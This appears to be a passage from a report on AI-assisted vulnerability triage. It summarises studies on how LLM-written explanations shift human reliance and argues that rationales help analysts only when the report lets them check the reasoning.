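Analysts already tend to move towards a value they can see, and a fluent rationale gives them another reason to accept it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

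The explanations did not improve accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that their reliance rose at least as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect on reliance, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

Rationales written by models can sway people even on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), such rationales changed how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions.

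*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite, using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its explanation. The model alone scored 60%. Explanations also helped people reject the model's wrong answers, though people still rejected fewer than half of them.

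The difference probably comes from how easily people could check the argument. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an explanation, but no description of a student can show whether that student will pass. Vulnerability fields can resemble either task. An analyst can quickly check a rationale for Privileges Required if the report states that the attacker wasn't logged in, but if the report doesn't mention logins, the rationale can only make a guess sound more convincing.
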